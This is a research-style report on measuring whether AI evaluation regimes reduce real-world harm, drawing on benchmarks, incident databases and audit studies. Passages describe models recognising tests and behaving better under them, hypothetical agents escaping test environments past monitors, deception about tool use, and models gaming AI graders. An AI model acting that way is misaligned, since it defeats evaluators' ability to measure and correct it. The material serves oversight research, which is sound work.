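**Test scores.** *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues describe many scores as proxies for proxies, because a prompt stands in for a dangerous situation and a grade stands in for what would have happened next. This means a toxicity score can fall by half without the harm falling by the same proportion.

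A test score is more useful when analysts combine it with how often the tested situation arises in actual use. Suppose two chatbots each give a bad reply to 2% of messages about self-harm. If one in 100 messages to the first chatbot concerns self-harm and one in 1,000 to the second, the first gives about 200 bad replies per million messages and the second about 20, even though their test scores are the same.

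Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that evaluators who use a safe stand-in for a dangerous task first check whether results on the stand-in predict results on similar safe tasks. This check can rule out poor proxies, but a stand-in that passes may still not predict harm.

Time to repair is more informative when analysts multiply it by an estimate of how often people exploit the flaw each day. If 50 people a day exploit a flaw, repairing it in three days instead of 30 prevents 1,350 uses, but if nobody has discovered it, a faster repair has no immediate effect. Analysts should measure the time from when the flawed model reaches users, because a developer that takes six months to find a flaw and one day to fix it has left people exposed for six months.

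**Rates in real traffic** reflect what users actually receive, and analysts can also use them to check tests. For example, Williams and colleagues compared their simulations with real traffic for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about the use of a tool. In the simulations, the new model wrote the next reply in real conversations with an older model.

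Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulations correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, in the categories where both methods applied. For GPT-5.4, however, they did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Their worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

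Measuring failure rates in traffic can still miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. By the rule of three, if a million conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, which could mean thousands of failures a day in a product that handles a billion conversations daily.

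**Near misses** are the closest to harm, but there are fewer of them to count. A reasonable compromise is to choose the proxy closest to the harm among those that occur often enough to compare. A developer with 20 near misses a year would need about two and a half years of data without the regime, and the same with it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the regime had halved them. The period without the regime has to be long enough to record about 49 near misses. At 0.02 catastrophes a year, recording 49 catastrophes would take 2,450 years.

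### Estimating the risk of catastrophe from near misses

Precursor analysis, a method from nuclear engineering, turns a count of near misses into an estimate of the risk of disaster:

expected catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Suppose that AI agents escape from their test environments 20 times a year, and that each escape has a 0.001 chance of ending in catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.02 catastrophes a year, or one every 50 years. If the near misses differ in seriousness, the analyst makes a separate estimate for each kind and adds them.

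Most of the uncertainty comes from the conditional probability, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Twenty near misses observed in a year are compatible with a true average of about 12 to 31 a year, so chance variation in the count changes the estimate by less than a factor of three. But if experts can't tell whether the conditional probability is 0.0001 or 0.01, the estimate could be anything from one catastrophe in 500 years to one in five years. Even if none of the 20 near misses ended in catastrophe, the conditional probability could still be as high as 0.14. Showing that it is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 near misses without a catastrophe.

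Analysts usually have to estimate the probability from how likely each remaining barrier is to fail. An escaped agent might cause a catastrophe only if a monitoring system misses it, a network block fails and staff don't intervene in time. If each barrier fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.001. But staff who rely on the monitoring system may fail to intervene half the time when it misses the agent, which raises the chance to 0.005. Yu and colleagues point out that risk assessments in engineering account for such dependence between failures, while AI benchmarks generally don't.

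A fall in near misses can also overstate a regime's effect. Suppose that 18 of the 20 escapes are minor, with a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe each, and two are serious, with a 0.009 chance each. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.0198 a year, and the two serious escapes account for about 90% of it. If a new regime prevents ten minor escapes and no serious ones, near misses fall by half but the expected number of catastrophes falls by only 5%. Researchers should therefore fix a severity scale before the regime starts and count each level separately. They also need to know whether people report near misses as readily as before, since changes in reporting are a problem for every incident database.

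### Extrapolating from common behaviour to rare behaviour

Another approach is to study how the chance of a bad answer varies between prompts, and extend the pattern to rarer cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using elicitation probabilities. If a model answers a dangerous request about once in 1,000 tries, that request has an elicitation probability of about 0.001. A bad answer can be unlikely for any single request but likely across many. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

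To forecast how dangerous the worst request would be in a much larger set, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each request in the test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Statistical theory predicts that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a straight line at the highest scores. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger set.

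The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 requests, it forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 requests, and came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because checking every possible useful answer would have taken too much computation.

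The largest set of requests in any of these forecasts was about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas real products handle billions. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their requests when a model refuses. New tools may also allow a kind of failure that never occurred in the test, and extending the line cannot reveal it.

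In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the elicitation probability of one request with fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and that the original was 1,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of them. The estimate for the original is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 attempts would probably produce no harmful answers.

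A single attempt can be misleading. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when they asked once, and to 74% when they asked 10,000 times. Rewording a request can also change the result. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised another model's estimated probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An evaluator who tests only one wording may therefore miss nearly all of the risk. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on small models and single exchanges.

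Both methods estimate the chance of a harmful answer, not the chance of an injury. They also miss any harmful answer that their automatic check doesn't detect.

### Proxies that fail once developers aim at them

A proxy that tracks harm well today can stop doing so if developers optimize for it. Yu and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it their target.

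*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which developers used one AI model to grade another's medical answers and then trained the second model on the grades. In one study, the trained model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on criteria that physicians had written and the developers had kept out of training. The study didn't measure harm to patients, so it shows only that the AI-assigned grades diverged from a better proxy, the physicians' criteria.

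Developers can cause the same problem without any training if they try many versions of a prompt and keep the one with the highest grade. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI grader, but by 13.1 points according to a grader from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Reporting only the overconfidence score would have made the prompt look like a clear gain in safety.

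Graders can also treat two versions of a model differently. In an example by Schultzberg, a change raises the share of good answers by 2 percentage points, but the grader is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version. The measured share therefore falls by 0.25 points. Running more test cases would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. A bias in the other direction can make a useless repair look effective.

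Testing on cases that developers haven't seen helps, especially if graders don't know which version wrote each answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that even a secret test set loses its independence once developers use its results to guide revisions. An annual testing regime therefore needs new cases each year and a measure of some outcome that it doesn't reward. Otherwise, researchers won't know whether systems have improved only on the audited tasks.

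### Models that behave differently under test

Test results can mislead even when developers haven't aimed at the test, because the model may recognise the test and behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each type of conventional test, it correctly identified 98.9–100% of the records as tests, and it mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It seemed to recognise most of the tests by their format, including exam-style questions.

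A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that recognition. A more direct sign is how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. GPT-5.2 did so in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. In the simulations built on real conversations, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

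If models get better at detecting tests, an evaluation regime could look successful without reducing harm. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it detects half of its tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.5%. If its successor has the same tendencies but detects every test, the measured rate falls by 60%, to 1%, although the danger to users is unchanged.

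Researchers can look for this by grading real traffic after release the same way they graded the test, then checking whether the gap between the two failure rates has grown. That works for deception about tools or bad medical advice, which occur often enough to measure. For a failure that may happen once in ten million conversations, evaluators still depend on tests, and they can't tell from a clean result whether the model is safe or has recognised the test.

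## Turning incident reports into harm rates

A model can't hide the injuries and losses it causes after release by recognising a test. But most of what outsiders know about those harms comes from incident reports, and the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. If incident reports double, exposure may have increased, AI may have become more dangerous, or journalists and companies may be reporting more of the harm it causes. A researcher has to separate these explanations before using the reports to judge whether an evaluation regime reduces harm.

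### The two main public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Contributors send in news articles, court filings and other documents, and human editors group those about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people.

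The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the larger AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a media-tracking service into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. At the time of the same count, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

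Both databases are growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a 55% rise. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. The table shows what the AIID's rise would mean under four invented assumptions about use and reporting.

| Change in use of AI | Change in the share of harms reported | Implied change in harm per use |
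|---|---|---|
| None | None | +55% |
| 1.5 times as much | None | +4% |
| 3 times as much | None | −48% |
| 1.5 times as much | Halves | +107% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, so the growth of the databases is not evidence that AI has become more or less dangerous per use.

Small changes in the reporting process can greatly change the share of harms that reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in one. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it, and then the people who run the database have to pick up the report and judge that it falls within scope. If 70% of harms passed each stage, 12% would reach the database. If 80% passed each stage, 26% would, so the count would more than double with no change in harm.

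Some kinds of harm pass these stages much more easily than others. Both databases would almost certainly record a fatal robotaxi crash in an American city, but they probably wouldn't record a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. If an evaluation regime reduced the second kind of harm, the incident counts in both databases would barely change.

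### Deciding what counts as one incident

To calculate a usable harm rate, we first need to define an incident, and official definitions differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The AIID includes near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" include only events where harm happened. Suppose a chatbot gives a suicidal user dangerous advice, and the user ignores it. The AIID could list the event as an incident and the OECD could list it as a hazard, but the company would not have to report it as a serious incident under the Act.

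It is also unclear whether a fault that harms many people, or recurs in many deployments, is one incident or many, and Sidhu and colleagues leave the question open. A study of a regime's effect can avoid choosing by recording both the number of people harmed and the number of separate faults. The first measures the outcome, and the second shows how many independent events caused it.

**Duplicates.** Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States. The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed repeated stories and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates occur partly because the monitor groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit that newspapers cover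 for months can enter it several times.

The AIID had fewer duplicates but a worse problem with single entries that covered many harms. Its two matches for 2024 were both suicides. Its 12 matches for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because one entry covered OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and another covered a survey of harmful chatbot personas. The measured increase in the same harm from 2024 to 2025 was therefore threefold, tenfold or more than five-thousandfold, depending on the database and how the data were cleaned.

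A study that asks whether harm fell after a regime began has to date each harm by when it happened. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that reports of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID lagged the events by 170 days on average. When they counted by report date, incidents seemed to be declining. When they counted by event date, one model showed a 44% rise about every 37 months, though a straight-line fit found no clear trend. The paper itself gives two dates for an accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 in one passage and January 2023 in another. In a study of a rule that began in July 2023, the choice between those dates would determine whether the accident counted as before or after the rule.

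Recent months look safer than they were, because some of their reports have yet to arrive. Epidemiologists correct for this by nowcasting, which divides the count so far by the share of reports that usually arrive in that time. If 60% of incidents normally reach a database within two months, 12 incidents recorded so far from two months ago suggest a final total of 20. The correction fails when delays change. For example, if a new law makes companies report within days, an analyst who still divides by 60% will wrongly infer a surge in harm.

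Each incident also needs a severity score, but experts struggle to agree on one. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa was only 0.31, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Using models makes it practical to score thousands of reports, but matching such low agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, and the test covered only ten incidents.

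A severity scale can also measure the wrong thing. When Abraham and colleagues weighted vehicle incidents by an existing AIID rating, none counted as "severe", even though people had died in well-known crashes in 2016 and 2018. The rating appears to reflect regulatory or social impact rather than physical injury. Plain physical categories, such as death, hospital admission or minor injury, are safer because a second person can check them against records.

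### Choosing and estimating the exposure

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the missing exposure figure the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. The paper's hardest example is healthcare, where the denominator could be every model output, every decision in which a clinician sees a recommendation, or every patient visit during which an AI system is running.

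Different denominators give very different rates for the same harm. Suppose a hospital records ten injuries in a year in which its AI systems produce a million outputs, clinicians make 50,000 decisions with the systems' help, and 5,000 patients stay there. The rate is one injury per 100,000 outputs, one per 5,000 decisions or one per 500 patients. If the hospital then sets its software to update every risk score twice as often, the rate per output halves, although no patient is any safer. A company can't inflate a good denominator without creating real opportunities for harm, so patients are a better choice here than outputs.

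When nobody publishes exposure data, researchers use a substitute, and their choice of substitute can determine the result. Abraham and colleagues also studied deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. They estimated exposure from the number of "stars" (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub, giving stars less weight as they aged. Between February and September 2025 the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average, because the number of stars had risen too. A fraudster can make 1,000 fake calls with one downloaded program without adding a star, so the adjustment can't show whether each attempt became less harmful.

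Crimes may have no usable denominator, because attackers don't declare their attempts and victims rarely report the failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and gave up. In annual data breach reports from Verizon, a telecommunications company, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and no source counted the attacks.

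Exposure is easiest to find for autonomous vehicles, but even there, finding it can take some guesswork. Federal records list 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, or 42%.

The second mileage figure is based on announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and on two estimates of its share of all autonomous miles, 49% and 68%. The researchers averaged the results. The crash rate falls by about 21% using only the 68% estimate and by about 54% using only the 49% estimate. The 68% estimate is also a poor guide to mileage because it is Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as other operators' cars. The crash rate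 probably did fall, but the size of the drop is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

### Media reports compared with California's collision records

Researchers can also check media-based data on autonomous vehicles against a better record, which is rarely possible. California requires companies that test these vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year, and it penalizes those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the AIID, which relies mostly on news coverage.

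The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025. The paper counts 85 months, but those dates span only 74, so either the count or the dates must be wrong. The AIID recorded up to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Delayed news coverage explains little of the mismatch, because shifting the AIID series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

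The researchers then used one set of rules to sort the months in each series into six phases, based on how many incidents there were and whether they were rising. The phases range from no evidence of harm, through rapid expansion, to harm that is rare and under control. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%, so

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

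which is almost no agreement beyond chance. Someone who had only the media data would have learned practically nothing about which phase the state's collisions were in.

The comparison makes the databases look further apart than biased reporting alone would. The AIID series includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising. It also had no incidents in 54% of months. The rules put those months in a phase that was impossible for any month of the state's series, so the two series could agree in at most 46% of months.

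Small numbers also weaken correlations. Suppose the state records an average of nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists cover a random 6% of them. Even this unbiased sample would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the full record. The observed correlation is lower still, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a researcher would have the same difficulty detecting a regime's effect whether bias or noise caused the low correlation.

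From December 2020 to November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger. That may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the rate divides incidents from several places by miles from one state. Dividing California's collisions by California's miles would give a sounder rate, because both figures would cover the same cars.

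The researchers also read the AIID articles without the state's data and identified the main changes in exposure: Waymo's arrival, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They conclude that experts can make sound judgements from incident reports even when a statistical model fails on them. But they already knew the industry's history, so this is weak evidence that a panel could do the same for a less familiar technology.

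### A harm rate for chatbots and self-harm

Chatbots have no equivalent of California's collision reports. Mengesha and colleagues therefore built both the harm and the exposure from published fragments. They asked how many conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm ended up with the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. They estimated the exposure in four steps:

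1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the United States.
3. They divided by ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from roughly 75% to 60%. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
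4. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal intent.

To estimate harm, they multiplied the number of these conversations by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's own tests of difficult conversations. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI's updates.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
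| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% |

Harm rose by two thirds while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by about 45%. In the framework, this trend is "mitigating", meaning that exposure grows but each use becomes less harmful. The other labels are "escalating" (exposure and harm per use both grow), "concentrating" (exposure shrinks but harm per use grows) and "receding" (both shrink). After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, the researchers gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "escalating" 10%, and "unclassifiable" the rest.

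The exposure estimate is useful because it shows how misleading a raw count could be. The fall in the harm rate is much less informative. It comes entirely from OpenAI's test results, so it isn't independent evidence that OpenAI's safeguards, or the tests that prompted them, reduced harm. The assumed 87% fall in bad replies between the first period and the last may also be too large, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on suicide and self-harm for OpenAI found only a 52% improvement over GPT-4o.

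The weights are also technically flawed because the framework treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, when the researchers calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users by 50%, both figures would be 50% too high and the rate would not change. The uncertainty in the rate comes from the share of bad replies and from whether OpenAI's figures apply to other companies' chatbots. Most of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are heavy users of companion apps that OpenAI's tests did not cover.

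Finally, the "harm" in the table is a chatbot's reply, which is only a proxy for injury.

### When more reports mean less harm

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a database always records 10% of harms, its count still doubles when harm doubles. But evaluation regimes often come with a duty to report incidents, which changes the share of harms recorded just as the regime begins, the point a researcher wants to study.

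Suppose AI products cause 100 serious injuries a year in a state, and 20 of them are reported. A new law then requires both testing and reporting. Injuries fall to 75, but 45 of them are now reported. The law has prevented a quarter of the injuries, while the number of reports has risen by 125%.

After Cruise stopped operating its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions in California's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the AI Incident Database (AIID) showed slightly more autonomous-vehicle incidents in the six months afterwards than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to heavy news coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but a researcher with only the media data would have seen no sign that the suspension worked. The state's figures show that Cruise caused less harm, but only because its cars stopped driving,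 not because they became safer per mile. Some of its passengers also presumably took other cars that could crash.

A small change in the share of fraud victims who report can produce a false trend. In US surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud, which criminals increasingly commit with AI, rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. A rise in the share of victims who complain from 4.8% to 7.3% would explain the whole increase, even if the number of victims had stayed the same. Multiplying both years by 20 to allow for victims who don't complain, as Mengesha and colleagues do, gives more realistic totals but leaves the trend just as doubtful.

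The best protection against changes in reporting is to use an outcome that someone else already records for another purpose, such as deaths, hospital admissions, police crash reports or insurance claims. A coroner records a suicide whether or not an AI company has to report it. If deaths and admissions fall while company reports rise, better reporting is the likelier explanation for the rise. But severe outcomes are rare, and death certificates seldom mention chatbots, so a study may have to count all suicides and accept the extra noise.

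A researcher can also compare reports of mild and severe harm. A death is hard to overlook even when no law requires reporting it, so better reporting should mostly add minor incidents. If reports of minor injuries triple while reports of deaths fall from ten to eight, the systems have probably not become three times as dangerous.

When regulators change how they count incidents, they can run the old method alongside the new one for a year or two. If the old method yields 30 incidents in a year and the new one yields 90, analysts can divide later counts by three to compare them with earlier years. They should calculate this ratio separately for each severity level.

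With two independent lists of the same harms, epidemiologists can even estimate how many both lists missed. The method is called capture-recapture:

estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B ÷ incidents on both

Suppose a media database records 40 injuries, a regulator records 100, and 20 appear on both lists. The regulator has recorded half of the injuries in the media database, so if it records the same share of all injuries, the total is 200. This estimate is too low if the same dramatic cases tend to reach both lists, as seems likely with AI. It is still more informative than either list alone, especially if the analyst calculates it both before and after an evaluation regime begins.

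### What current reporting duties will supply

California's rules for autonomous vehicles are the only ones in the table below that produce both halves of a rate.

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's vehicle-testing rules | Companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads | Every collision, and miles driven | Ten days for collisions, yearly for miles |
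| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

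Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers harms that matter to an evaluation study, and its short deadlines should make events easier to date. A separate article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish them. The European Commission's template includes fields for when an incident started, ended and was detected. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it leaves unclear whether an incident ends when the company repairs the system or when people stop suffering harm.

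Outsiders may also have to wait for incident reports. In April 2026, Santoro expected EU incident reporting to begin that August. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Few reports about those systems are likely before then.

California's SB 53 covers far fewer events. It defines critical safety incidents as deaths or injuries caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Such deception counts even if nobody is harmed, so a count of critical safety incidents would mix harms with near misses. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. Neither law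 requires the reports to be made public.

These state laws can alert officials to a dangerous event, but they won't produce a harm rate. They apply to only a handful of companies, the events should be very rare, and a year without any would be consistent with a wide range of risks. The laws also leave out most of the harm that people already suffer from AI. For example, the definition doesn't clearly require a report when a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself.

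Regulators could make the reports much more useful by asking companies for the date each harm occurred and for monthly exposure in a fixed unit, such as conversations or active users. Abraham and colleagues suggest also recording, for each incident, whether anyone had audited the system before its release. Without that record, even complete and accurate harm rates would not show whether evaluated systems cause less harm than unevaluated ones.

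## Comparing evaluated products with unevaluated ones

The most direct way to find out whether evaluated products cause less harm is to compare them with similar unevaluated products. The closest existing studies do this for facial analysis software and AI medical devices. They measure errors and recalls rather than injuries, and the products were not chosen for evaluation at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

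### The companies that Gender Shades named

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose program is called Face++. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen so that women and people with darker skin were well represented. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

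The researchers ran this audit in May 2017, sent the companies their results that December and publicly named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a program's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

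| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The usual way to analyse such data is a difference in differences. It subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the evaluated group, which removes anything that affected both equally, such as better training methods across the industry:

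effect = (named, 2018 − named, 2017) − (unnamed, 2018 − unnamed, 2017)

The average gap at the named companies fell by 22.4 points, and the average gap at the other two was 26.9 points in 2018. Nobody tested those two in 2017, so one of the four numbers is missing. If we call it x, then

effect = −22.4 − (26.9 − x) = x − 49.3

If Amazon and Kairos made no progress between the two tests, x is 26.9 and the audit reduced the gap by about 22 points. If they started with the same average gap as the named companies, x is 29.6 and the reduction is about 20 points. The effect is zero only if x is 49.3, which seems unlikely because the two companies' programs would have to have done hardly better than a coin toss in 2017 on the group they handled worst. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't draw conclusions about how fast the unnamed companies improved without a baseline, but they still conclude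 that the audit was much more effective for the companies it targeted. The bounds support that conclusion only if both groups would have improved by about the same number of points without the audit, and they are based on only five companies.

The way the researchers chose the companies affects how far we can trust this assumption. They picked the original three for reasons such as market share and influence, not for bad scores, so there is no particular reason to expect that their scores would have improved anyway. They added Amazon after its sales to police became public, and Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit. Kairos therefore also knew about the problem, and if that led it to improve its program, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

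Lighter-skinned men make a poor second comparison group within each company, even though the audit gave nobody a reason to improve the programs for them. Their error rate barely changed, while the rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. But IBM's error rate for lighter-skinned men was only 0.3% in 2017, or about one face in 385, which left little room for improvement. A generally better program could therefore have produced the same pattern as a repair aimed at darker-skinned women.

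IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Together with the timing, this is evidence that the audit changed their decisions, but only moderate evidence, because either company might already have been preparing a new version.

A company's own account of its progress can be much too favourable, even when it models its test on the auditors'. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the faces on which its program was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every face for which a program gave an answer. The error rate had fallen by about 31 points since 2017 according to IBM's figure, but by about 18 according to the auditors'.

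### Smaller gaps on the audited task and large ones elsewhere

By October 2019 Amazon had also had a public audit. That month *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) compared it with Microsoft and with Clarifai, which had never been publicly audited. The study used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, and tested five tasks instead of one. The table gives the gap between the best and worst groups in percentage points.

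| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender (audited before) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The two audited companies had almost closed the gender gap, but the unaudited one had not. Amazon's result is the more informative of the two, because in August 2018 it had been in the comparison group with a gap of 31.4 points. We can't measure its improvement by subtracting 0.5 from 31.4, because the two tests used different photographs. The programs also named most of the celebrities correctly, so the companies had evidently trained them on pictures of the same people. This may have made the test easier than one with strangers' faces.

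The audited companies had gaps of about 29 points on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may give companies a reason to fix only the task that the auditors test. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that the audits worsened performance on other tasks, because nobody had measured the companies' age gaps before the audits.

Clarifai's smaller gaps on age and smiles don't show that it is a better product. It detected smiles correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 80% for Microsoft and 94% for Amazon. A program that guesses at random has no gap because it is equally inaccurate for every group, so researchers who compare products on disparities should always report overall accuracy as well.

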